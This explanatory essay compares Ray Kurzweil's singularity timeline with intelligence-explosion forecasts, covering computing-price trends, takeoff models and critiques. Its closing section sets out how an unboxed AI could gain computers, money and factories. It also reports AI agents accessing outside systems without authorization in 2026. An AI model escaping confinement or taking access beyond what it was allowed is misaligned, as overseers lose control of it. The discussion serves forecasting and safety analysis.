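# Kurzweil's singularity timeline and the intelligence explosion: two forecasts of what follows human-level AI

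## What do Kurzweil and the intelligence-explosion theorists each predict?

The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, is its best-known forecaster. He expects artificial intelligence (AI) to match human intelligence by 2029 and dates the singularity to 2045, when he thinks people will have merged with the machines they built. An older line of thought began in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one superior to itself. He called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". Theorists who follow Good expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a few years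 at most, and some expect it to take months or less.

Kurzweil and the intelligence-explosion theorists both predict that machines will surpass human intelligence and then help to improve themselves. They disagree about how quickly further changes will follow.

### The basic terms

*Human-level AI* does nearly all intellectual work as well as people do. A single system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and design its products. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. Kurzweil has used more than one standard. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, that is, to converse so well that a judge could not tell them from people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him predicting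 that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...". This is a much stronger claim, because a machine could pass the Turing test and still be unable to run a laboratory.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does some or all of the work of making better AI, which then does that work even better. Suppose a model discovers a cheaper way to train models, and its makers use the method to train a successor, which finds the next such method in half the time. People may still be involved at every step. The loop requires only that better AI makes the next improvement come sooner or makes it larger.

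The *takeoff* is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long this transition takes. If human-level AI arrived in January 2030 and superintelligence in June of that year, the takeoff would last five months.

A *boxed* AI runs on a computer with restricted contact with the world. For example, one operator might type questions into a machine with no network connection and read the answers off a screen. An *unboxed* AI can use networks, money, outside computers and people. It might rent servers with money it had earned and hire a technician to maintain them. The difference affects how quickly an AI can improve as well as how safe it is, because an AI that can get more computers can use them to improve itself.

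### Where the words come from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording is Ulam's summary, although later writers often attribute it to von Neumann, and Kurzweil prints it as a direct quotation from him. Ulam connected the idea to a worry that people might one day lose interest in science, and the passage does not mention thinking machines.

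Good described the machines but did not use the word "singularity". He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity, and observed that designing machines is one of those activities. Whether an intelligence explosion follows from that observation is discussed later.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, put the two ideas together. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed remarks on the subject to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. He gave a fuller statement ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he quoted both Ulam and Good and noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence was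 the essence of the singularity, and that without it people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

Kurzweil instead based his idea of the singularity on trends in technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that progress in information technology is exponential because each advance helps to produce the next, and that this acceleration leads to the singularity. His 2005 book added the date, 2045.

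### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has several meanings because its origins are mixed. *Models of Singularity* (2011), the abstract of a survey of the field, lists accelerating change, self-improving technology, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, among other meanings. Three senses matter for the argument between Kurzweil and the intelligence-explosion theorists.

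Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought that science-fiction writers, whose work is to extrapolate, had felt it first. They found that careful extrapolation now led, quite soon, to a future they could not describe, because its characters would be cleverer than the author.

Kurzweil mainly predicts that humans will merge with machines. *The Six Epochs* describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thought and technology, after which no distinction between human and machine remains. Microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries would extend human thinking. The machine part of each mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would come to predominate. Kurzweil (2005), in *singularity q + a*, wrote that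 the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". In a later statement, reproduced in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold by merging" with AI. Either prediction could come true without the other, since the first is about the power of machines and the second is about the intelligence of people who merge with them.

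In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. A process in time can do the same. Suppose the speed of computers doubles after two years, again after one more year, and again after six months, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to four years, so the speed passes every finite number before four years are over. Such a curve is a *finite-time singularity*. No physical process could follow it to the end, and few people who write about the subject think progress would literally become infinite.

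Ordinary exponential growth stays finite at every date. A quantity that doubles every year is about a billion times larger after thirty years, but it is still finite. Kurzweil often describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but that curve is also finite at every date. He says the growth will look vertical to people without enhancement, although "from a mathematical perspective, there is no discontinuity". His word "singularity" therefore describes how the growth would look to people living through it, rather than a mathematical feature of the curve.

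He also borrows Vinge's sense of "singularity", comparing 2045 to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. But he rejects Vinge's conclusion that we can't foresee what lies beyond it. Kurzweil points out that physicists reason about the inside of black holes without having visited one, and he describes life after 2045 in considerable detail, including what people will do with their digestive systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), classed accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion as separate schools of thought. The distinction between the first two makes sense, because the future would be unusually predictable if technology followed curves smooth enough to date the singularity decades ahead, whereas Vinge's view implies that it will soon become unusually unpredictable.

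An intelligence explosion is a process, and it need not end in any of these kinds of singularity. AI might improve itself very fast for a year and stop at some limit well above human ability. People would then face a superintelligence without having merged with machines, and growth would have remained finite.

### The two forecasts side by side

Kurzweil, like the intelligence-explosion theorists, predicts self-improving machines. He wrote that machine intelligence will have access to its own design and improve it in an "increasingly rapid redesign cycle", and that the singularity comes when this cycle becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In another essay, *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote of a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence".

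Kurzweil expects self-improving machines to continue a long-running trend, while Good and Vinge expect them to break it. Kurzweil argues that technical change has been accelerating for a very long time and would eventually become too fast for human researchers to sustain. In his view, machines that redesign themselves remove that limit, so the acceleration continues. For Good and Vinge, once the researchers are themselves products of the research, the past rate of progress can't be used to predict the future rate.

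Recent versions of the intelligence-explosion forecast are more specific about what AI would improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, in which better AI programs are enough to keep progress accelerating, from one that also requires AI to design better chips and a "full-stack" explosion that requires AI to improve chip production as well. The software feedback loop is the fastest because the only delay is training new models, while the chip-production loop is the slowest because it requires building factories.

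| | Kurzweil | Intelligence-explosion theorists |
|---|---|---|
| **What drives progress** | The law of accelerating returns: each advance in information technology helps to produce the next | AI research by AI: each system helps to build a better one |
| **Who or what improves** | People and machines together, until they merge | AI systems: their software, and perhaps their chips and chip factories |
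| **Time from human-level AI to the singularity or superintelligence** | Sixteen years, from 2029 to 2045 | Months to a few years; Vinge considered even days |
| **Shape of growth** | Exponential or "double" exponential; extremely steep by 2045, always finite | Faster than exponential while the loop gains strength, then some limit |
| **Expected outcome** | Good on the whole, with serious dangers on the way | No common view: from the rescue of humanity to its extinction |

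Not every theorist fits neatly into one column. Vinge thought that computers linked closely to their users, or biological improvements to the human brain, might produce superhuman intelligence, and he suspected that amplifying human minds would be easier than building artificial ones. This is close to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines. But Vinge still expected a runaway, because he thought superhuman intelligence would speed up progress whether it was biological or artificial.

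The third row matters most. Two people can agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2029 and still expect very different things of 2031. On Kurzweil's timetable, the singularity would still be fourteen years away. Someone who expects a takeoff of months would expect superintelligence to have existed for a year by then. Forecasters who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, with one saying 2029 and another 2060, can also both expect the takeoff to last a few months. Evidence that human-level AI is close therefore doesn't, by itself, support either account of the interval that follows.

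The gap between Kurzweil's sixteen years and the few months comes partly from a real disagreement about speed and partly from different endpoints. Superintelligence only has to surpass the best human minds by a wide margin, while Kurzweil's singularity requires machine intelligence that dwarfs that of all humanity, as well as a merger of humans and machines. He expects AI to far surpass people once it has matched them, so on his timetable superintelligence could appear well before 2045.

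### What counts as optimism

Kurzweil is an optimist who expects AI to arrive early and, with some reservations, to turn out well. He described the coming epoch as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warned that it would also amplify the human capacity for destruction. His remedies can be thin. When asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, he answered that it would have to be a more intelligent AI. When pressed on what would restrain that one, he referred the questioner to a chapter of his book.

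Vinge was optimistic about how soon superhuman intelligence would arrive, but less so about its consequences. He wrote that "for all my rampant technological optimism" he would sometimes feel easier viewing it from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results, and thought others might be more frightening.

Good firmly believed in the intelligence explosion but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this condition in 1993, but when Kurzweil used the same passage at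 the head of a section in 2005, he ended the quotation just before it.

The intelligence explosion is therefore a prediction about how fast AI will improve. What a superintelligence would do with its abilities is a separate question. A disaster could also happen without an explosion. The gravest existing danger Kurzweil named in 2005 was a virus that a terrorist could engineer with ordinary biotechnology tools.

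## How does Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil starts from a graph of how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money will buy. He extends the curve and compares it with his estimate of how much calculation a human brain performs, which tells him when a cheap computer will match one brain and when the world's computers will far exceed all human brains combined. For 2029 he also needs a forecast about software, where he has far less to measure.

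### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil presented the law as a fact about all evolution, biological and technical. The methods from one stage help create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous chips. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the next stage.

He backed this with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

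dW/dt = kW

The model's solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, Kurzweil gets the "double" exponential behind his long-range projections. The model can't show that progress really is exponential, because its second assumption already contains that result. Growth would be slower if later discoveries took more computing power than earlier ones. Evidence for exponential progress therefore has to come from history.

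Kurzweil plotted the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Calculations per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits.

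Each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. Kurzweil claims that when one flattens, engineers turn to another, and the overall curve keeps climbing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to succeed it. The most impressive part of his case is that the curve continued across such different machines, since no single physical technique can explain it. But four successful transitions do not guarantee that the fifth will come on time.

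### From the price of computation to 2045

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) uses a rounder 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces every neuron in detail. At 10¹⁶ per person, ten billion people make 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity.

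He then estimated how much machine capacity the world would add each year. Annual spending on computation was about $100 billion in 2005, and he expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030. At that level of spending, the capacity added each year would be a billion times what $1,000 buys.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculations per second for $1,000** | 10¹⁷, perhaps 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
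| **Yearly spending** | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| **New machine capacity each year** | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| **Ratio to all human brains (10²⁶)** | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because of the billion in the last cell. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, has the same steps and totals as the book. However, it dates the final step to the "1940s", an obvious slip, and leaves the upper figure of 10²⁹ without a source because it omits the price of 10²⁰, which Kurzweil thought specialised chips and computers shared over the internet might achieve.

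By these figures, the computing capacity the world adds each year would equal that of all human brains by the early 2030s. Kurzweil does not place the singularity then because this "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". AI Impacts reasonably objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough, and that a factor of a billion makes more sense as an upper limit on the date. If Kurzweil had chosen a factor of a million, the same arithmetic would have put the singularity around 2040. The group also points out that he compares the capacity of machines added each year with the total capacity of existing brains, though this matters little if computers last only a few years.

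The brain estimate seems to be the least certain number in the calculation, but because growth is exponential, even a large error in it would change the date only modestly. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, which is the gap between Kurzweil's own two figures, reaching the correct number would take about ten more doublings. At one doubling a year, the singularity would move from 2045 to 2055. Under the formula in the 2001 essay, where doublings come faster as time passes, it would move by only six or seven years.

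The same feature makes the date very sensitive to the doubling time. To go from 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045, the computing power that 1,000 dollars buys must double thirty times in thirteen years, or once every five months. Starting from the higher figure of 10²⁰, it must double every eight months. Kurzweil put the doubling time at one year in 2005. If it had stayed there, 1,000 dollars would first buy 10²⁶ calculations per second sometime between 2052 and 2062, depending on which of his starting points is used.

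### What prices have done since

Kurzweil was confident that the pace would quicken. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the computer he had shared with other students at MIT, which filled half a building. He said the phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar, and predicted that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years", which would require performance per dollar to double every ten months.

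The pace has been about half that. *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, Honigmann's (2024) review of Kurzweil's latest book, reports that a dollar bought 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion in 2024. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or one doubling every nineteen months.

Kurzweil's own recent figures also give a doubling time of about nineteen months. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest point on his graph. (He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but the two numbers give about 19 quadrillion.) He also described the graph as "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time has stayed constant. In 2001 he had stressed that the line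 curved upwards, and the 2045 calculation depends on that curve.

If computing prices keep improving at the pace of 2005 to 2024, a trillion dollars in 2045 will buy between five and fifteen times the capacity of all human brains, not the billion times Kurzweil expected. No plausible increase in spending would close that gap. Computing would reach the price he predicted for the mid-2040s only in the 2080s.

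The same test does not undermine the 2029 date. The 2001 essay predicted that 1,000 dollars would buy one brain's worth of calculation by about 2023, but on Honigmann's figure it bought roughly a four-hundredth of that in 2024. Part of the shortfall may be a matter of definition, since Kurzweil was counting the simple operations of a neural network, which he reckoned were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. But nobody has to build human-level AI for 1,000 dollars. At 2024 prices, his 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about 200,000 dollars, and even the cautious 10¹⁹ cost about 200 million, which a large company can afford. AI can also improve faster than chips get cheaper. Honigmann cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AI improves by a factor of just over four every year, while computation per dollar rises by little more than half, so bigger budgets and better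 software must account for the difference.

### Must the curve flatten?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the first part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, which biologists use for animal populations:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. The growth rate is proportional both to X and to the remaining room, M − X. For example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely at first, then slow down as the grass runs short. While X is far below M, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, and the difference reaches 15 per cent only when X is about 13 per cent of M. Cumulative US oil production fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it.

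In oil production, world population and transistor counts, Modis finds that growth begins to have a serious effect on society when it reaches 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling. If that holds generally, a trend that already looks explosive can grow by at most another factor of 14, far less than Kurzweil's factor of a billion.

Kurzweil answers that although each technology follows an S-curve, the next one takes over. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves lies inside a larger one, which also flattens. Kurzweil accepts this, but he thinks physics puts the final ceiling very far away. In the book, he estimates that a one-kilogram computer could eventually perform between 10⁴² and 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. The two men therefore agree about the shape of the curve but disagree about its ceiling, M, which is hard to estimate from the early part of a logistic curve.

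So far, the evidence on computing goes against Modis's number. He expected transistors per chip to increase at most another eightfold. Transistor counts and prices are different measures, but at the average pace of the past two decades, a dollar bought nearly 200 times as much computation in 2024 as in 2012. That is well above a factor of 14, so his rule set the ceiling too low, at least for prices.

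Modis has a stronger case outside computing. Kurzweil's book treats US economic output as exponential, but Modis shows that a logistic curve fits it much better, with a chi-squared error of 1,112 against 3,250. Some of that improvement comes from the logistic curve's extra adjustable parameter. Modis has also tested the wider claim that history is speeding up. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes in a later update that an exponential trend in major historical milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His logistic trend puts the next around 2033. This is weaker evidence than the economic data, because whether a year contains a "cosmic" milestone depends on who draws up the list.

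### The software of intelligence

Even if the hardware arrives on schedule, it still has to do something intelligent. Kurzweil illustrates the problem with a kilogram of ordinary rock, calculating that its electrons change state often enough to amount to 10⁴² calculations per second. This is ten million billion times his figure for the whole human race, but the rock does no useful computing because nothing has organised the activity. The Technium, a website about technology, calls matching neurons to transistors a "very crude comparison". Kurzweil agrees that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and calls software the more critical part.

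In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of scan data were both doubling every year, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that the software would be ready by the end of the 2020s, some years after the hardware. But doubling the data about the brain does not necessarily double our understanding of it. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil shows the field is moving quickly in some sense but never converts its speed into years.

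Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this step in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain scientifically, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and they thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that scientific understanding advances irregularly, through discoveries such as the adult brain's ability to rewire itself, and that it faces a "complexity brake" because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Copying a brain also requires understanding, they argued, because even a perfect scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave. They judged that AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch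 and was not improving exponentially.

In *Kurzweil responds*, published later that month, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, had cited only the 2001 essay, and had ignored the book's arguments. He had a point, because the book does deal with complexity. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million. Little more than half of this describes the brain. The brain's initial design is therefore smaller than the program for Microsoft Word, and it produces an enormous organ by repeating simple patterns. In the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons, one wiring scheme recurs billions of times. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a patch of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses.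 Like a person or a rabbit, the simulation learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, and when the researchers damaged it, it failed much as an injured rabbit does.

The genome argument limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but it is weak evidence of how long people will need to work the design out, since even a short computer program can take years to decipher. Kurzweil also concedes that a brain's complexity grows about a billionfold as it learns from the world, and none of that added complexity is in the genome. However, AI Impacts finds that Allen offers too little support for his claims about slow progress, and that settling the matter would require proper measures of progress in both neuroscience and AI.

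The third route progressed fastest. Large language models learned from enormous quantities of text, without brain scans, and their success makes the verdict on AI "from scratch" look much too pessimistic. They also bypassed the programme to which Kurzweil's 2005 book devotes a whole chapter. His 2001 essay came closer. It mentioned training large neural networks to understand language as one possibility among several, and predicted that computers would be reading on their own by the second decade of the century. Kurzweil may still prove right about 2029, but if he does, the annual doubling of brain data will have contributed little to the result.

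### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil predicts that a machine will match one person in 2029, and he has a bet on it. He expects the merger and the billionfold expansion of intelligence in 2045. Between those dates, he expects AI to pull ahead of people because computers can share what they learn. One of his companies spent years teaching a computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds, whereas each person who wants to know French has to learn it individually.

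For the years between 2029 and 2045, Kurzweil mostly predicts changes to the human body. In his 2001 essay, he expected robots the size of blood cells to become practical by 2030, first to scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035. He told Science Friday that for each year a person lives, medical progress now gives back about four months of life expectancy. When it gives back a full year, ageing will no longer bring death closer, although accidents still could. By 2045, he expects the brain to connect wirelessly to computers in the cloud, so that the answer to a question appears in a person's thoughts without their having to type into a phone.

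He set all this out again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and kept both dates. By his account, when he first named 2029, in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference thought human-level AI was more likely to take a hundred years. Opinion had since shifted toward earlier dates, and he told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was "now starting to look like a conservative view". He conceded to Science Friday that human-level AI would probably come sooner, but he evidently did not think this would bring 2045 forward: "I'm sticking with that prediction".

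Kurzweil's reasoning for the dates has changed more than the dates themselves. When Science Friday asked him about 2045, he talked about connecting the brain to the cloud and didn't mention the billionfold ratio he had used to derive the year. He also said human-level AI would require "about a trillion" calculations per second, a ten-thousandth of the 2005 figure. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 dollars, but that is still a tenth of the 2005 figure.

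His confidence that it will go well comes largely from the merger. He told BBC Science Focus that the singularity is the point "where we no longer have control of AI", and in 2001 he had already called the idea that people can pull the plug on AI an illusion. This does not alarm him, because he expects the intelligence that takes over to be an extension of human civilisation and, in large part, of the people themselves. He also has personal hopes for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him on a planned re-creation of his late father, which he thinks could be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

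He also argues from history. He told Science Friday that income per person in the United States is ten times what it was a century ago, and that world poverty has halved in twenty years, although most people believe it has grown. New technologies have destroyed jobs for two centuries, but new jobs that nobody could have described beforehand have replaced them. He thinks people are too gloomy because they foresee the problems an invention will cause more easily than the remedies.

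Honigmann accepts much of the technical forecast but rejects this part. He calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics" and argues that every technology in the book will at first create losers faster than it improves society as a whole. The book proposes only a "thoughtful re-evaluation" of the rules on 3D-printed guns that scanners can't detect, for instance. Kurzweil's historical examples don't fully answer this objection, because most of them describe changes that took decades. When Science Friday asked Kurzweil what worried him most about the approach to the singularity, he said it was the speed, because the railways took decades to eliminate jobs and "now it's happening very, very quickly".

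## How would an unboxed superintelligence improve itself?

Kurzweil's forecast for the years after human-level AI is mostly about changes to the human body, but theorists of the intelligence explosion expect the decisive changes to happen in the research departments of AI companies. Their argument starts from Good's observation that designing intelligent machines is itself intellectual work.

### From one artificial researcher to thousands

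If a company trains a model that is as good at AI research as its own staff, it can copy that model instead of training another. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one. The computers that trained the model could therefore run many copies of it as soon as the training ended.

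The copies could also work quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. That ratio of ten million is a poor measure of how much faster an AI would think, since one step of its reasoning can take an enormous number of cycles, but it leaves room for a large speed-up.

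Another Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimates how fast such a workforce would grow. The computing power available for running models has risen about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. Together these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI and people contributed equally at first, a year later AI would contribute about 24 times as much as people, and the total would have grown thirteenfold. This growth requires both trends to last until AI matches human researchers, but it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. So far, people and growing budgets have sustained the trends.

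Recursive self-improvement begins when the copies work on their own software. If they found a way to run the same model on half the chips, the company could run twice as many copies on the computers it already owns. Later the copies might design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. The pace depends on whether the copies' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

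### Effort and resistance

Bostrom puts this race into one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. It includes the work of the system itself, the project's staff, and anyone else whose results the project can use. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much of that effort a given gain requires. Bostrom calls the relation qualitative because nobody has settled how to measure any of the three quantities. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, Benthall (2017) writes the system's effort and the effort of people outside it as separate terms, which makes it easy to try out the relation with invented numbers.

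In a hypothetical example, 100 engineers work on an AI that initially contributes as much research as 10 people. This contribution serves as a crude measure of the AI's intelligence. If each researcher-year of work, whether by a person or the AI, adds one more researcher's worth to that contribution, recalcitrance stays constant at 1.

| Years elapsed | AI's contribution, in researchers | AI's share of all effort | AI's contribution if only the engineers worked on it |
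|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| **1** | 199 | 67% | 110 |
| **2** | 713 | 88% | 210 |
| **3** | 2,109 | 95% | 310 |

After about seven months, the AI does as much of the work as the engineers. Bostrom calls this point the *crossover*, because from then on the system's progress depends mainly on its own work. By the end of the third year, progress would hardly slow if the company removed all 100 engineers.

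The result is very different if recalcitrance rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, so that an AI twice as capable is twice as hard to improve. From the same starting point, the AI would take three years to reach 100 researchers' worth, and its growth would slow towards a steady 10 a year. Benthall shows more generally that if effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear rather than explosive. Bostrom considers the opposite case, where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His system doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times more capable within 18 months.

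Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance, although Benthall claims he never does. He argues that a takeoff could still be fast if recalcitrance rose only moderately while effort grew quickly. He also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, but these are less convincing now than when he wrote them. One is that a machine which had just learned to read with a ten-year-old's understanding could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Another is that a program running on one personal computer could expand thousands of times over for a million dollars.

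In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an early online discussion of the chapter, one reader asked why an AI that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and doubted that developers would have left cheap hardware unused. The reader was right on both counts about large language models, which companies train from the start on vast amounts of online text and on some of the largest computers in existence. Bostrom had conceded that a project that already needed costly supercomputers could not expand cheaply, and he did not rule out a slow takeoff. His hardware argument still holds only in that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company can turn one artificial researcher into thousands.

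### Three loops, from months to years

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, which apply this relation to different parts of the AI industry. The times below are rough and describe the present pace of work.

| Loop | What AI improves | What the loop needs | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Training methods, model designs, data | Existing computers, with enough capacity for experiments | Weeks to months, mostly to test ideas and train the next model |
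| **Chip design** | The computation each chip can do | Existing chip factories, sometimes with new equipment | Many months, to design, make and install the chips |
| **Chip production** | The number of chips the world can make | New factories, with their machinery, materials, power and labour | Years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that the software loop matters most for a sudden takeoff because, if it can sustain an explosion by itself, hardware limits will not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. That condition is demanding, since it assumes that recalcitrance does not rise too steeply while the amount of hardware stays the same.

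The two physical loops are slower but can go further. In 2014, Bostrom thought custom chips might give a one-off gain of ten to a hundred times. AI companies already have part of that gain because they now use purpose-built chips. He expected new factories to take several years each, but thought a superintelligence would greatly shorten that time. The loops can also start one another. For example, a company whose software loop had produced a million expert engineers would have good reason to assign some of them to work on chips.

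### What changes outside the box

A boxed AI can complete only the software loop. It can design a better chip, but somebody outside has to make it. If its developers let it, though, it can rewrite its training code, test the changes on small models and train a successor, all on the computers it already has. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin in a laboratory with no internet connection. If the AI can only answer an operator's questions, however, each improvement would have to wait for people to carry it out.

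Benthall thinks that self-improvement inside a box would soon stall. He treats prediction as a central part of intelligence and argues that a system can only improve its predictions so far unaided. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions by thinking alone, and it has to get new data from the world. These limits exist, but Benthall does not show that any AI is near them. Exact calculation is infeasible for most realistic problems, so a system could keep improving its approximations for a long time.

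*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion, illustrates how much room for improvement there might be. In its illustration, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, halves perhaps five to ten more times before research reaches its limits, which would make the model between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper to train. This range is a guess, but it describes a very large, finite gain.

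An unboxed AI can keep improving after its software gains run out. Bostrom expects the computing power it can buy to rise roughly in proportion to its spending at first, and cloud services would spare it the wait for hardware. Prices would rise later, as AI took up more of the world's computers. Laboratories would supply the new data that Benthall says a closed system lacks, but cells take time to grow, however clever the experimenter. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development. Access to factories would let the AI complete the two physical loops.

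Release would therefore enlarge an intelligence explosion, but it would not normally start one. Extra computers let an AI try more ideas, but a system that is bad at AI research will not become good at it by gaining access to money. A company can also release an AI deliberately by connecting it to the internet and letting it spend money, usually because customers will pay for that. In 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorization. These incidents show that confinement can fail, but not that an AI can use such access to make itself more capable.

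### Could one system outgrow the rest of the economy?

An unboxed AI would have to compete with everyone else for chips, electricity and customers. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could outgrow all its competitors. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the essays from that exchange, and "foom" refers to the sound of a very sudden takeoff.

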